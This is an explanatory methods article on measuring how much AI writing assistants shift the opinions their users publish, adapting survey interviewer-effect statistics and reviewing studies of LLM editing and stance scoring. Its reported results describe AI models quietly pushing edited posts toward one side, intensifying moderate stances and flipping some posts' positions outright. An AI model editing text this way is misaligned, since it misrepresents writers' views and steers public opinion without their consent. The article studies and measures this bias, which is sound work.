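# Estimating how far one AI writing system shifts the opinions expressed by its many users

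## Interviewer effects and AI systems that edit many people's writing

An AI intermediary is an AI system that drafts, edits or explains text on its way from one person to others. For more than two years, the professional networking site LinkedIn ran a prominent example, a feature that rewrote users' draft posts before publication. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) imagine a user with mildly favourable views about AI in schools trying such a feature. The user writes that AI might be a useful tool for personalising education. Clicking "Improve my post" turns this into a call to embrace AI and "revolutionize education for every student". The user finds the new version more engaging and publishes it. The effect of one such edit is small, but the same model also edits other users' posts, and if its edits favour the same side each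 time, a very large number of posts shift towards that side.

LinkedIn has since withdrawn the feature, but the practice is widespread. YouTube has generated video summaries from transcripts, and X uses its Grok model to explain posts to readers. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude do similar work when someone pastes in a draft. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) estimate that hundreds of millions of people draft and refine text with AI, and that requests for writing help number in the tens of billions a month. Those figures cover all kinds of writing, so the figures for writing on political and social questions are smaller by an unknown factor.

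Stance is the position a text or person takes on a stated proposition, scored from against to in favour. If everyone writes through the same AI system, their published posts cannot show how far it moves their stance, because there are no comparable posts written without it. Survey researchers have worked on a very similar problem for about a century, because an interviewer who questions many people can influence all of their answers. An interviewer effect is the part of a recorded answer that is due to who asked the question rather than who answered it.

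### Early evidence from surveys

In 1929 the American statistician and sociologist Stuart Rice published a short study of destitute men in New York. Twelve interviewers had seen about 2,000 applicants for charity. They asked each man why he was destitute, and they also wrote down their own explanation. Rice compared the results of two of the twelve. NORC's *Isolation, Measurement, and Control of Interviewer Effect* (1953), a large review by the National Opinion Research Center in Chicago, gives the figures. In the men's own answers, the share who gave a particular reason was 11% for one interviewer and 34% for the other. In the interviewers' ratings the gap was wider still, 29% against 73%. Rice concluded that the interviewers had communicated their bias to the men, since the differences agreed with what he knew of each interviewer's predispositions. (Later retellings usually make one of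 the two a prohibitionist, who heard a lot about drink, and the other a socialist, who heard a lot about industry.)

NORC calls Rice's study the first reported study of interviewer bias but considers its findings uninterpretable, for three reasons. Rice gave results for only one question and one rating, which he said were probably the most extreme, and left out the other ten interviewers. Chance presumably decided which interviewer each man met, but Rice did not show that the two groups of men were alike. He also did not prove that the bias had passed from interviewer to respondent, since an interviewer who expects a certain answer may hear it even if the respondent didn't give it. The findings still illustrate the problem well, and any study of a writing AI has to meet the same objections.

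Daniel Katz reported a larger comparison in 1942. He sent nine white-collar interviewers and eleven wage workers into equivalent working-class rental areas of Pittsburgh, where each group questioned about 600 people. According to NORC, the white-collar group almost consistently recorded more conservative opinions. The difference was 18 percentage points on one question about labour, and the gaps were larger among respondents who belonged to a union or had a relative who did. Some of this may reflect whom the interviewers chose, because they were filling quotas and the white-collar group tended to pick people who were somewhat better off.

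More recent work finds similar patterns. *Measuring Support for Women's Political Leadership* reviews research on face-to-face surveys in low-income countries, where an interviewer's headscarf can alter answers about gender equality. In African surveys, people are more likely to express discriminatory attitudes towards other ethnic groups when the interviewer shares their ethnicity.

Interviewers can have a large effect on answers even when ideology and identity play no part. In 1946 Shapiro and Eberhart studied four professional interviewers from the US Veterans Administration who had helped design the questionnaire and who travelled and worked together. Each interviewed 80 to 90 veterans, and randomisation made their assignments equivalent. The answers they obtained still differed significantly on 10 of 34 questions. On one factual question, the share of answers that agreed with the agency's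 own records ranged from 36% for one interviewer to 75% for another. Shapiro and Eberhart traced the differences to interviewing technique, such as how hard each interviewer probed.

### Bias and variance

These studies mix two kinds of error. Interviewer bias means that the interviewers, taken together, push answers in one direction, while interviewer variance means that they push by different amounts or in different directions. Olson, Smyth and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects* that interviewers' characteristics and behaviour can bias responses even where the variance is small.

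Interviewers can agree with one another even when the survey's average is wrong, and disagree when it is right. Suppose 20 interviewers each question 50 people on a scale from 0 to 100, and the true average is 50. If every interviewer raises the answers by 5 points, the survey's average is 55, but a supervisor who compared the interviewers' results would find nothing wrong because they agree perfectly. If ten interviewers raise the answers by 5 points and the other ten lower them by 5, the supervisor would see an obvious problem, even though the survey's average is the correct 50.

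Survey organisations have long relied partly on differences of opinion among their interviewers to limit the bias that individual interviewers introduce. Cahalan, Tamulonis and Verner analysed 51 questions in 1947 and found that interviewers' own opinions were significantly related to the answers they recorded on three-quarters of them. A calculation that assumed interviewers were evenly split in their opinions found that the resulting distortion was small, though it could reach 5% or 6%, because errors on the two sides largely cancel. If a single AI edits everyone's writing, there is no other editor with opposing opinions to offset its errors.

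### The intra-interviewer correlation and the design effect

The usual measure of interviewer variance is the intra-interviewer correlation, ρ (rho), which is the share of the variance in answers due to differences between interviewers. It ranges from 0, when it makes no difference which interviewer a person gets, to 1, when everyone who speaks to the same interviewer has the same recorded answer.

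When ρ is above zero, two answers given to the same interviewer resemble each other slightly, and 50 interviews by one person carry less information than 50 interviews by 50 people. The design effect, the factor by which this clustering multiplies the variance of an estimated mean, is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of interviews per interviewer. Each answer shares its interviewer with m − 1 others, and each of those adds ρ.

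Olson and colleagues give the standard case, ρ = 0.02 with 50 interviews per interviewer. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98, so the variance nearly doubles. Standard errors rise by about 40%, because they are the square root of the variance and √1.98 ≈ 1.41. A survey of 1,000 people by 20 such interviewers is about as precise as a survey of 505 people (1,000 / 1.98) with no interviewer effects.

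Olson and colleagues report values of ρ from 0.001 up to 0.20 and larger, with medians typically below 0.02. *The anchoring method*, an article published by Statistics Canada, cites a 1986 analysis by Groves and Magilavy of nine telephone surveys, in which the average ρ for a survey was between 0.002 and 0.02. It also cites values of around 0.30 for biometric measures, which require the person collecting the data to carry out a physical procedure. The table applies the formula to values in this range. Its last column uses a workload well above an ordinary interviewer's.

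| ρ | Where values of this size occur | m = 20 | m = 50 | m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | Low end of the telephone survey averages | 1.04 | 1.10 | 3.00 |
| 0.02 | High end of the telephone survey averages | 1.38 | 1.98 | 20.98 |
| 0.15 | Sensitive questions asked face to face | 3.85 | 8.35 | 150.85 |
| 0.30 | Biometric measures | 6.70 | 15.70 | 300.70 |

The row for 0.15 is based on a trial of HIV self-testing in Zambia. *The influence of interviewers on survey responses among female sex workers* analyses the answers 965 women gave to 16 randomly assigned interviewers. The interviewers accounted for over 15% of the variance on most topics. The share was highest for questions on sexual behaviour, substance use, violence and psychosocial wellbeing, and lower for demographic and cognitively simple questions. With about 60 women per interviewer, a ρ of 0.15 gives a design effect of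 nearly 10.

Interviewers can also influence the results when a question calls for judgement. In a study published in 1951, Stock and Hochstim had ten carefully trained interviewers rate how dilapidated a set of dwellings was, and interviewer error accounted for 90% of the total variance of the estimate. In a companion study with about 1,000 respondents, interviewers had no significant effect on a simple factual question or a simple opinion question, but they did have one on a question that tested respondents' knowledge. The standard error for that question was 2.6%, compared with 1.5% from sampling alone. Squaring the ratio of those two figures gives a design effect of about 3.

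The size of m matters as much as the kind of question. The Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, a large annual telephone survey of health in the United States, has design effects of 10 or more for some state-level estimates, including average self-rated health. According to *The anchoring method*, Elliott and West looked in 2015 at the more than 1,000 papers that use these data and found no evidence that any substantial proportion had accounted for interviewer effects. For an AI system with a million users, a ρ of 0.0001, far too small for most surveys to detect, would give a design effect of about 101.

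### Interpenetrated samples and the multilevel model

All of this assumes that we can separate an interviewer's influence from chance differences among the people interviewed. Katz could not fully do this, because his interviewers had some choice of respondents. The problem is worse in many household surveys, where each interviewer works in a single area to save travel. If the answers from that area are unusual, we can't tell from the data whether the residents or the interviewer made them so. Statisticians call this problem aliasing, and it arises when two causes always occur together in the data.

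P. C. Mahalanobis, the founder of the Indian Statistical Institute, developed the classic remedy in the crop and household surveys he directed in Bengal in the 1930s and 1940s. He divided one sample at random into several interpenetrating subsamples, each spread over the whole area, and gave them to different investigators. The subsamples' averages should differ only by chance. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the investigators are responsible. An interpenetrated design gives each interviewer, or each AI intermediary, a random part of the same sample.

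Feldman, Hyman and Hart published a study of this type, set in Denver, in 1951–52. They divided the city into five roughly equivalent sectors and drew a random sample of 270 people in each. Nine interviewers worked in every sector, and each was assigned a random ninth of its sample, or about 30 people. The open questions showed an interviewer effect, but the closed questions did not, apart from judgemental ratings such as the condition of a dwelling. In one sector, the average number of separate answers per respondent to the open questions ranged from 0.8 for one interviewer to 2.6 for another. This contrast is convincing because randomly assigned groups of residents are unlikely to have differed that much in talkativeness.

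To turn such data into an estimate of ρ, researchers fit a multilevel model, a regression that estimates average effects together with the variation between groups. The simplest version is

yᵢⱼ = μ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is the answer that person i gives to interviewer j, and μ is the overall average. The term uⱼ is how far the answers given to interviewer j tend to lie above or below μ, and eᵢⱼ is everything else that makes one person's answer differ from another's. The model treats the 20 values of uⱼ as draws from one distribution with mean zero, rather than as unrelated quantities, and estimates the variance of that distribution, σᵤ². If σₑ² is the variance of eᵢⱼ, then ρ = σᵤ² / (σᵤ² + σₑ²).

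Suppose that answers on the 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 25, or a variance of 625. With ρ = 0.02, interviewers account for 12.5 of that variance. The square root of 12.5 is about 3.5, so a typical interviewer moves respondents' answers up or down by about 3.5 points, which few people would call negligible. The variance of the survey's average is then 12.5 divided by the 20 interviewers plus the remaining 612.5 divided by the 1,000 respondents, or 0.625 + 0.6125 = 1.2375. Without interviewer effects it would be 625 / 1,000 = 0.625, so the ratio is 1.98, as before.

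Only adding interviewers can shrink the first of those two parts. Doubling the number of respondents while keeping the same 20 interviewers leaves it at 0.625. This is inconvenient for a survey with 20 interviewers, but it is a much bigger problem where three or four AI systems do most of the editing, because millions more users would add almost no information about how the systems differ.

Like the made-up survey above, the model cannot detect a shift that all interviewers share. The uⱼ average zero by construction, so if every interviewer adds 5 points, the 5 points go into μ and the model shows no interviewer variance.

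### From interviewers to writing AI

Like an interviewer, a writing AI comes between a person's opinion and the words that represent it, and it brings the same habits to everyone it deals with. Developers shape those habits much as training shapes an interviewer's. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025), which concerns language models that conduct survey interviews themselves, likens the instructions and worked examples in a model's prompt to the training of a human interviewer. People also choose their AI system, so the users of one may differ in politics from the users of another, much as the residents of one interviewer's area differ from those of the next. Randomly assigning writers to systems addresses this problem for the same reason that random assignment did in Denver.

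Bias probably matters more relative to variance for AI systems than for interviewers, because a survey organisation's interviewers are a varied group, whereas the leading AI models seem to err in the same direction. Röttger and colleagues had readers rate writers' unaided and AI-assisted paragraphs on 20 scales from 0 to 100, including the writer's apparent extremity, confidence and clarity. The average absolute change across the scales was 8.8 points for Claude, 8.7 for DeepSeek and 8.6 for ChatGPT. The size of the change on individual scales differed between models, but no two models produced significant changes in opposite directions on the same scale. An analyst who looked only at variance between the systems would therefore miss most of their effect. However, these averages cover many kinds of impression, and the models could still differ in how they shift the narrower measure of stance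 towards one side of an issue.

A writing AI differs from an interviewer in ways that affect the measurement. An interviewer mostly influences what the respondent says, while the AI changes the wording itself. The closest parallel in Rice's study is the interviewer's written rating, which varied more between the two interviewers than the men's own answers did. In a survey, the interviewer's influence distorts the measurement but may leave the respondent's opinion unchanged. When a writing AI alters a text, other people read the altered version, so the shift in expressed opinion is real even if the writer's private view never changes.

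A survey respondent rarely sees what the interviewer wrote down, but a writer sees the AI's version and can correct or reject it. This ought to limit how far the AI shifts the opinions people express, though the evidence suggests it does so less than one might hope. When Röttger and colleagues asked writers to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, the writers changed something only 23% of the time, and usually very little. They preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63% of 4,503 cases. People writing under their own names to colleagues or voters may well be more careful than paid participants. An estimate should score the text that the writer finally accepts, because the model's raw output includes changes that writers would never have published.

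The last difference helps the researcher, because a draft often exists from before the AI edited it, whereas there is no record of what a respondent would have said without the interviewer. Subtracting the draft's stance from the final text's stance gives the change for each writer, and the average change can reveal a shift common to all AI systems, which interpenetration alone cannot. But the draft tends to be missing in the cases where the AI changes the stance most. In the same experiment, the average change was 10.5 points when the AI received only a number expressing the writer's level of agreement, and 10.2 when it received bullet points. It was 6.0 when the AI was asked to improve a full paragraph and 4.8 when it was asked to rewrite one. Röttger and colleagues could measure the first two cases only because they had also required everyone to write an unaided paragraph, which ordinary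 users who type a few notes don't do.

Published AI studies have already made much of this transfer. Röttger and colleagues assigned AI models to writers at random, kept the unaided text, and fitted multilevel models with terms for readers, writers and propositions. Tsirtsis and colleagues had several AI models improve posts that people had written without AI. They then fitted a multilevel model to the difference in stance between the original and edited posts, with terms for the individual text and the wording of the request. Because no writer was present to accept or reject the edits, their main analysis kept only the edited posts that stayed on the original side of the issue, on the assumption that a user would be unlikely to share the others.

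Neither study's main model treats the AI systems as interviewers in the full statistical sense, with effects uⱼ whose variance is estimated. Röttger and colleagues enter the three systems as separate fixed conditions, and Tsirtsis and colleagues fit each system on its own. This is sensible with so few systems, because three values give very little information about a distribution. But it means that a ρ for AI intermediaries, and a design effect for people who share one, are extensions from survey practice, and that the value of 0.0001 used above is an illustration rather than a measurement. Applying the anchoring technique from *The anchoring method* to writing AIs is also an extension. The technique was built for surveys without random assignment and relies on an anchor variable, which for a writing AI would be a measure related to the writer's stance that the AI cannot have changed.

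## Defining the shift, and why a single shared AI hides it

Before measuring how far a writing AI shifts opinions, a researcher has to decide which shift to measure. Statisticians call this target quantity the estimand. The same AI can have a large effect under one definition and none under another, so two studies that seem to disagree may simply have different estimands. To define the shift completely, a researcher makes a choice from each row of this table.

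| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Whose stance? | The published text's; the one readers perceive; the writer's own |
| Which comparison? | Offering people the AI or not; using the AI or not |
| Which change? | Directional shift; extremity shift; the whole curve of edited against original stance |
| Which AI? | One named model; the range of possible models |

### The text, its readers and its writer

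The simplest outcome is the stance of the published text, which a trained coder or a classifier can score. Readers may understand the text differently, so the stance they perceive is a separate outcome. A third is the writer's own opinion, which may not change at all. Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of writers with the writers' self-reports and found that AI assistance made those impressions less accurate.

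An experiment in *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) shows why the text and its reader should be treated separately. A language model writes a short argument for a given stance on a five-point scale, from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly". In a second call, with no access to the first, the same model reads the argument and picks the stance it expresses. Liu and colleagues ran this on nine models and 112 debate topics. They also had nine people label 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments on the proposition that the use of AI should be abandoned.

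When the instruction was to write for "Agree", all 20 arguments expressed disagreement, so the shift was already in the text. When it was to write for "Disagree", most human readers saw ordinary disagreement, but GPT-5.4 consistently read the same arguments as strong disagreement, so the shift came from GPT-5.4's reading. This check covers a single proposition, but it suggests that a text can affect people who read it themselves differently from people who read an AI summary of it.

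Experiments on the writer's own opinion must account for the possibility that explaining a view changes it, whoever is listening. *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (IDEA at The Ohio State University, 2025) describes a trial in which 2,243 American adults answered questions about immigration and tariffs. Some talked to an AI interviewer that asked follow-up questions, and others took a standard survey. Those who talked to the AI ended up with slightly more polarised views (by 0.064 on immigration and 0.045 on tariffs). Without the comparison group, such a small change would have been hard to distinguish from the normal variation in people's answers.

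For the question of how one AI affects the opinions people express, the published text is the natural main outcome.

### Offering the AI and using it

Offering people an AI has a different effect from having them use it, because some people decline. In 16% of cases in Röttger and colleagues' main experiment, the writer preferred the unaided paragraph. The main analysis excludes these cases, on the reasoning that those writers would not have shared the AI's version. Its headline result, that writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, therefore approximates the effect of using the AI.

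The same figures give a rough estimate of the offer's effect. If the 16% publish their own paragraphs and everyone else publishes the AI's, the average effect over everybody is 0.84 × 4.5, or about 3.8 points. Another 21% had no preference. If they also keep their own words, and the AI's effect is the same size in every group, the average falls to 0.63 × 4.5, or about 2.8 points.

The effect of offering a button is more useful to a platform deciding whether to add or remove it. It is also easier to estimate, because the platform controls who sees the button but not who clicks it. The effect includes changes in who posts, which comparing drafts with final texts cannot detect. An "improve my post" button may encourage people to post who would otherwise have stayed silent. If those people lean one way, the balance of published opinion shifts even if the AI preserves every stance exactly. Survey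 interviewers similarly affect both who agrees to take part and what participants answer, as Ackermann-Piek, Schröder and colleagues (2019) point out in *Interviewer Effects in Standardized Surveys*, a guideline from the German institute GESIS.

Whether writers would accept an edit also matters for the edits that Tsirtsis and colleagues excluded because they moved a post to the other side of an issue. Such edits were sometimes very common. Google's gemma-3-12b-it turned 61% of the posts against feminism into posts in favour, while only 0.4% went the other way. In another case, a user posted a sarcastic remark about ice cracking in summer, with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax, and a Ministral model returned an earnest post about thinning Arctic ice that ended with a call for climate action.

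Most people would presumably reject that edit if they noticed it. But flips mostly go in the same direction as the model's general bias, so leaving them out makes the estimated shift too small if some users let them through. Tsirtsis and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with the flips included.

### Directional shift and extremity shift

A directional shift is the average signed change in stance towards one side of an issue. An extremity shift is the average change in distance from the middle of the scale. Suppose half of an AI's users start at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100 and half start at 60. If the AI moves them to 30 and 70, the average stays at 50, so the directional shift is zero, but the extremity shift is 10 points. If it instead moves everyone up by 10 points, to 50 and 70, the directional shift is 10 points and the extremity shift is zero, because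 half the users move 10 points closer to the middle and half move 10 points further away.

Something close to the first case occurs in practice. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4 turned "Agree" into "Agree strongly" 78% of the time and "Disagree" into "Disagree strongly" 86% of the time. In a population split evenly between those two moderate stances, the outward moves come to 0.82 of a step on the five-point scale. Their signed average is only 0.04 of a step, towards disagreement. (About 8% of the "Agree" cases also flipped to the other side, which raises the full directional shift to between 0.12 and 0.16 of a step.)

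Llama-3.3-70B is much more lopsided. It intensified "Agree" 14% of the time and "Disagree" 82% of the time, and it turned more than a quarter of the "Agree" cases into disagreement. For the same population, this gives a directional shift of 0.6 to 0.8 of a step. All these figures reflect both how the model writes and how it reads, so they don't estimate what human readers would perceive.

Measuring a directional shift also requires a consistent rule about which direction is positive. Röttger and colleagues' 100 propositions include equal numbers that clearly fit left-wing and right-wing views. An AI that pushed every text to the left would raise agreement with the left-wing propositions and lower it with the right-wing ones, so the average change in agreement could be zero. To detect a political lean, a researcher has to reverse the scores on one set before averaging. This problem does not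 arise when the concern is a single issue, such as gun control.

### Dependence on where people start

An AI can also have different average effects on different groups of users. Tsirtsis and colleagues describe this with a straight line, which they also use in a model of a social network:

y = mx + (1 − m)ν

Here x is the original stance on a scale from 0 to 1, and y is the stance after editing. The point ν (nu) is the one stance that the AI leaves unchanged. The weight m lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller m means a stronger pull towards ν. Subtracting x and averaging over all users gives

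average shift = (1 − m)(ν − x̄)

where x̄ is the users' average original stance.

If m = 0.8 and ν = 0.7, a population that averages 0.5 shifts by 0.2 × 0.2 = +0.04, or 4 points on a 100-point scale. One that averages 0.7 does not shift, and one that averages 0.9 shifts by −0.04. In the second population, the AI still moves a user at 0.5 up to 0.54 and a user at 0.9 down to 0.86, but these changes cancel out in the average. A statement such as "this AI shifts opinion by 4 points" is therefore incomplete without a description of the users, and an estimate from one platform may not apply to another.

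With m below 1, the line can only pull people towards ν, so it cannot describe an AI that pushes both sides outward. Setting m above 1 would do that, but it would also put some users beyond the end of the scale: with m = 1.2 and ν = 0.5, someone who starts at 1 would end up at 1.1. An outward push needs a curve that flattens near the ends. For their simulations, Tsirtsis and colleagues estimated such a curve for each topic without assuming its shape, essentially by averaging the edited stances of posts with similar original stances.

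Liu and colleagues' tables are a coarser version of the same thing, giving the probability of ending at each of five stances from each of five starting points. A single average can hide large differences between those starting points. GPT-5.4 preserved the original stance 59% of the time when all five were weighted equally, but the figure would be 99% if every user held a strong view and 14% if every user held a moderate view, on either side. A researcher who publishes the whole curve or table lets others weight it by the views of their own users.

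Regression to the mean can bias estimates of the curve. Any score of an original text contains some random error, and very low scores are partly due to that error. Texts with those scores will tend to score higher the second time, even if they haven't changed. If error makes up 20% of the variance in the original scores, an AI that changes nothing will appear to have an m of 0.8.

Röttger and colleagues found that writers whose own paragraphs put them at the 10th percentile of apparent confidence gained 18.3 points with AI assistance, while those at the 90th percentile gained only 2.6. Random error could explain part of that gap, but probably not all of it, because the overall standard deviation of apparent confidence also fell, from 24.1 to 20.5.

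### Why more texts do not help

Suppose that a researcher has settled on the directional shift in published texts and has a million posts, all edited by one AI. In the multilevel model of the previous section, each post's score is the sum of the overall average μ, the intermediary's own shift u and an individual remainder e. If J intermediaries share n texts equally, the variance of the mean score is

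σᵤ²/J + σₑ²/n

With a single AI, J is 1, and the first term stays at σᵤ² however many texts there are.

Suppose the total variance is 1 and ρ is 0.02, so that σᵤ² is 0.02 and σₑ² is 0.98. The mean of a million texts written through one AI then has a variance of 0.02 + 0.98/1,000,000, which is almost exactly 0.02. The mean of 50 independent texts has the same variance, since 1/50 is 0.02. So the million texts carry about as much information as 50 independent ones about what people would have written without the AI. The table gives the equivalent number of independent texts for other cases.

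| AI systems sharing the texts | 1,000 texts | 10,000 texts | 1,000,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 167 | 196 | 200 |
| 20 | 505 | 911 | 999 |

With one AI, the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ, so the usual survey standards are a poor guide. Ackermann-Piek and colleagues suggest that a ρ below 0.05 needs no action, and they recommend a maximum of between 10 and 50 interviews per interviewer. The 0.05 threshold is reasonable as long as people follow that limit on interviews. But a ρ of 0.04 would reduce a million texts written through one AI to the equivalent of 25 independent texts.

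For a million texts scored on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, a ρ of 0.02 means a standard error of about 3.5 points. The textbook formula, which assumes the texts are independent, gives 25/√1,000,000, or 0.025 points. A researcher who relied on it would claim to know the average to within a small fraction of a point, but could easily be off by several points.

Even 3.5 is optimistic, for two reasons. The million posts can't be used to estimate σᵤ², because a single AI provides no variation between AIs, so ρ has to come from another source. The formula also leaves out any shift that all AIs share. *Decision System Engineering* (2026), which simulates job interviews, describes a bias common to every interviewer as one "which no average removes".

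### Aliasing, and the missing reference

If the million posts average 56, the users' unaided average, μ, might be 50 with a shift, u, of 6. It might equally be 56 with no shift, or 60 with a shift of −4. We can estimate only the sum μ + u from these posts. The two terms are completely aliased because all the users wrote with the same AI.

*The anchoring method* explains that interviewer variance cannot be estimated directly in surveys where each interviewer works in only one area, such as the US National Survey of Family Growth, because interviewer effects are aliased with area effects. This matters little to an analyst who only wants a correct standard error for the survey's average, since treating each area as a cluster captures the variation due to interviewers and residents together. With one AI, clustering doesn't work either, because there is only one cluster.

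Comparing platforms that use different AIs does not remove the aliasing, because the platforms also have different users. Comparing posts from before and after an AI's launch does not remove it either if the news or the mix of users changed in the meantime. Ackermann-Piek and colleagues warn that a model which ignores areas will exaggerate interviewer effects, because they will include some of the differences between areas. A platform can remove the aliasing with an interpenetrated design, by giving a random part of its users a different AI, or none.

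Giving some users no AI also reveals any shift that all the AIs share, because those users serve as a reference. Surveys seldom have such a reference. Ackermann-Piek and colleagues explain that few studies look at interviewer bias because this usually requires a true value, which is rarely available.

Two of the examples they cite show how researchers can sometimes find a reference. In a 2008 study by Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau, respondents claimed higher grades than they had earned, and the researchers could check those claims against the true grades. Opinions have no true value to check against, but answers collected in another way can serve as the reference. Chang and Krosnick found in 2009 that people were more likely to support extra federal help for African Americans when an interviewer administered the survey than when they answered without one.

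A study of a writing AI can use either kind of reference. An unaided draft corresponds to the true grades, and a group that writes without AI corresponds to the survey without an interviewer. Subtracting either one removes μ and leaves the AI's whole shift, so larger samples now give a more precise estimate of it. If the changes from draft to final text have a standard deviation of 15 points, 10,000 pairs give a standard error of 0.15 points. Comparing 10,000 assisted writers with 10,000 unassisted ones, on a scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, gives a standard error of about 0.35 points. This comparison is less precise because the two groups contain different people.

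The draft is the more precise reference but also the more questionable one. Someone who expects an AI to polish a post may write a blunter or lazier draft than they would have published. People also revise their own work, so some of the change between a first draft and a final text would have happened anyway. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) addresses the second problem by comparing AI edits with human revisions of the same first drafts. The human revisions typically changed emotional language in any category by less than 5%, while the AI edits increased emotional language overall and added more words associated with positivity and trust. These results measure emotion rather than stance, but the same comparison would work for stance.

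### One named model or models in general

Once a reference is chosen, the remaining uncertainty depends on which AI the question is about. The effect of one named model on a given set of users is a fixed quantity. Collecting more texts makes the estimate of it more precise, and σᵤ² does not add to the uncertainty. A regulator investigating a particular product needs only this estimate.

Predicting the effect of a model that does not exist yet requires knowing how much effects vary across possible models, and only testing more models improves that estimate. If models' effects follow a normal distribution, testing three models gives a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation that runs from about half the observed value to more than six times it. With nine models, as Tsirtsis and colleagues tested, the interval would run from about 0.7 to 1.9 times the observed value. But those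 nine come from only five families, and they suggest that overlapping training data may explain why the families have such similar biases. Nine related models provide less information about the full range than nine independent ones would.

A named AI model is also less stable than a single interviewer. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, that the traditional concepts of survey error still apply to AI, but that researchers must adapt them to models that give different outputs each time and change unpredictably when providers update them. Röttger and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and a version of GPT-4o, so their results may not apply to the models now offered as Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT.

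Settings and instructions can matter as much as the model version. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to check its work as an impartial reviewer would and raised its reasoning effort to medium, the share of "Agree" cases that became "Agree strongly" fell from 78% to 27%. The shift is therefore fixed only for a given version, task, instructions and settings. If the provider updates the model halfway through a study, the result is an average of two effects, weighted by the number of texts each version edited.

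## Scoring the stance of a text

Measuring any of these shifts requires a stance score for every text. A writing AI may move stance by only a few points on a 100-point scale, so a modest scoring error can be as large as the effect. An error that raises every score equally disappears when researchers subtract one group's average from another's. Errors that affect AI-edited texts more than human ones bias the comparison, and a larger sample doesn't reduce them. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a paper on statistical analysis with labels from language models, warns that in large samples "the bias stays while the standard error vanishes".

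### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns to score texts from examples that people have labelled. Tsirtsis and colleagues built theirs from embedding models, which turn a text into a list of about 4,000 numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. For each topic, they took human-written texts labelled as in favour or against and averaged the lists on each side to get two reference points. A new text's score runs from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), depending on how much closer its list is to one point than to the other. They scored every text with five embedding models and averaged the results, weighting each model by its accuracy on 40 held-out texts per topic.

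Such a classifier needs little compute to score millions of texts, and it gives the same text the same score every time. Its main drawback is that it needs labelled examples. Tsirtsis and colleagues had between 361 and 1,568 per topic, all from existing datasets.

The ensemble correctly classified the stance of 90.1% of texts in a collection of single-sentence arguments and 86.6% in a collection of tweets. Accuracy ranged from 81.6% for tweets on feminism to 93.4% for arguments on cloning. Abortion appears in both collections, so the researchers could build the classifier on one and test it on the other. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 87.6% to 84.4% on the tweets and from 83.8% to 83.2% on the arguments. All of these tests used human-written texts, so the ensemble's accuracy on AI-edited posts is unknown.

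A classifier that is right 90% of the time on each side of an issue still understates a shift in opinion. Suppose an AI raises the share of posts in favour from 50% to 60%. The classifier measures the original share correctly as 50%, because its errors cancel out. Of every 100 later posts, it correctly counts 54 of the 60 in favour and mistakenly adds 4 of the other 40, for a total of 58. It therefore reports an increase of 8 points instead of 10.

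This type of classifier also has no category for texts that take no side. When Tsirtsis and colleagues studied the notes that Grok writes to explain posts on X, many of the notes were neutral, so the researchers used GPT-5.4 as a judge instead.

### Human readers

Human readers can recognise neutrality, irony and qualified support. They should not know which texts an AI has edited, since their opinion of AI could influence their scores.

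Readers disagree, but averaging several readers' scores gives a more reliable score. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between texts. If one reader's scores have a reliability of 0.3, the average of ten readers' scores has a reliability of 10 × 0.3 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 0.81. Averaging reduces only the errors that differ from reader to reader, so if everybody misreads a text in the same way, the average is wrong too.

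The drawback is that human scoring requires many readers. Röttger and colleagues wanted about ten readers per paragraph and gave each reader ten paragraphs, so they needed roughly 10,000 people for 10,000 paragraphs. At that rate, scoring a million posts would require about a million readers.

A researcher can save money by training a model to predict readers' ratings. Röttger and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the average ratings of 6,756 paragraphs. On new paragraphs, its predictions of the stance readers perceived were off by 6.15 points out of 100 on average. Random errors of that size would largely cancel out over thousands of texts, but errors that were consistently too high or too low for AI prose would bias the average.

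### Language models as judges

A general-purpose language model can score stance from written instructions, without labelled examples. In *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, Li, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested several current models on labelling 3,006 English texts and 2,584 turns in Chinese conversations as in favour, against or neutral. The table also includes Jev, a model built to choose between fixed options, and a small Qwen model that the researchers fine-tuned on labelled examples. The last column scales up the cost of the English test.

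| Model | Accuracy, English texts | Accuracy, Chinese conversations | Cost per million English texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 78.5% | 74.7% | about $1,300 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.8% | 72.5% | about $1,570 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.8% | 58.3% | about $71 |
| Jev | 78.1% | 58.4% | about $25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 79.3% | 61.0% | not reported |

These figures look worse than the 90.1% above partly because the models had three labels to choose from. The small fine-tuned model did best on single English texts, so price is a poor guide to quality there. On conversations, the expensive models did much better. GPT-5.6 confused support with opposition 35 times, compared with 373 for Jev. All the prompted models did worse when the target was a full claim rather than a noun phrase, which matters here because a proposition is a full claim.

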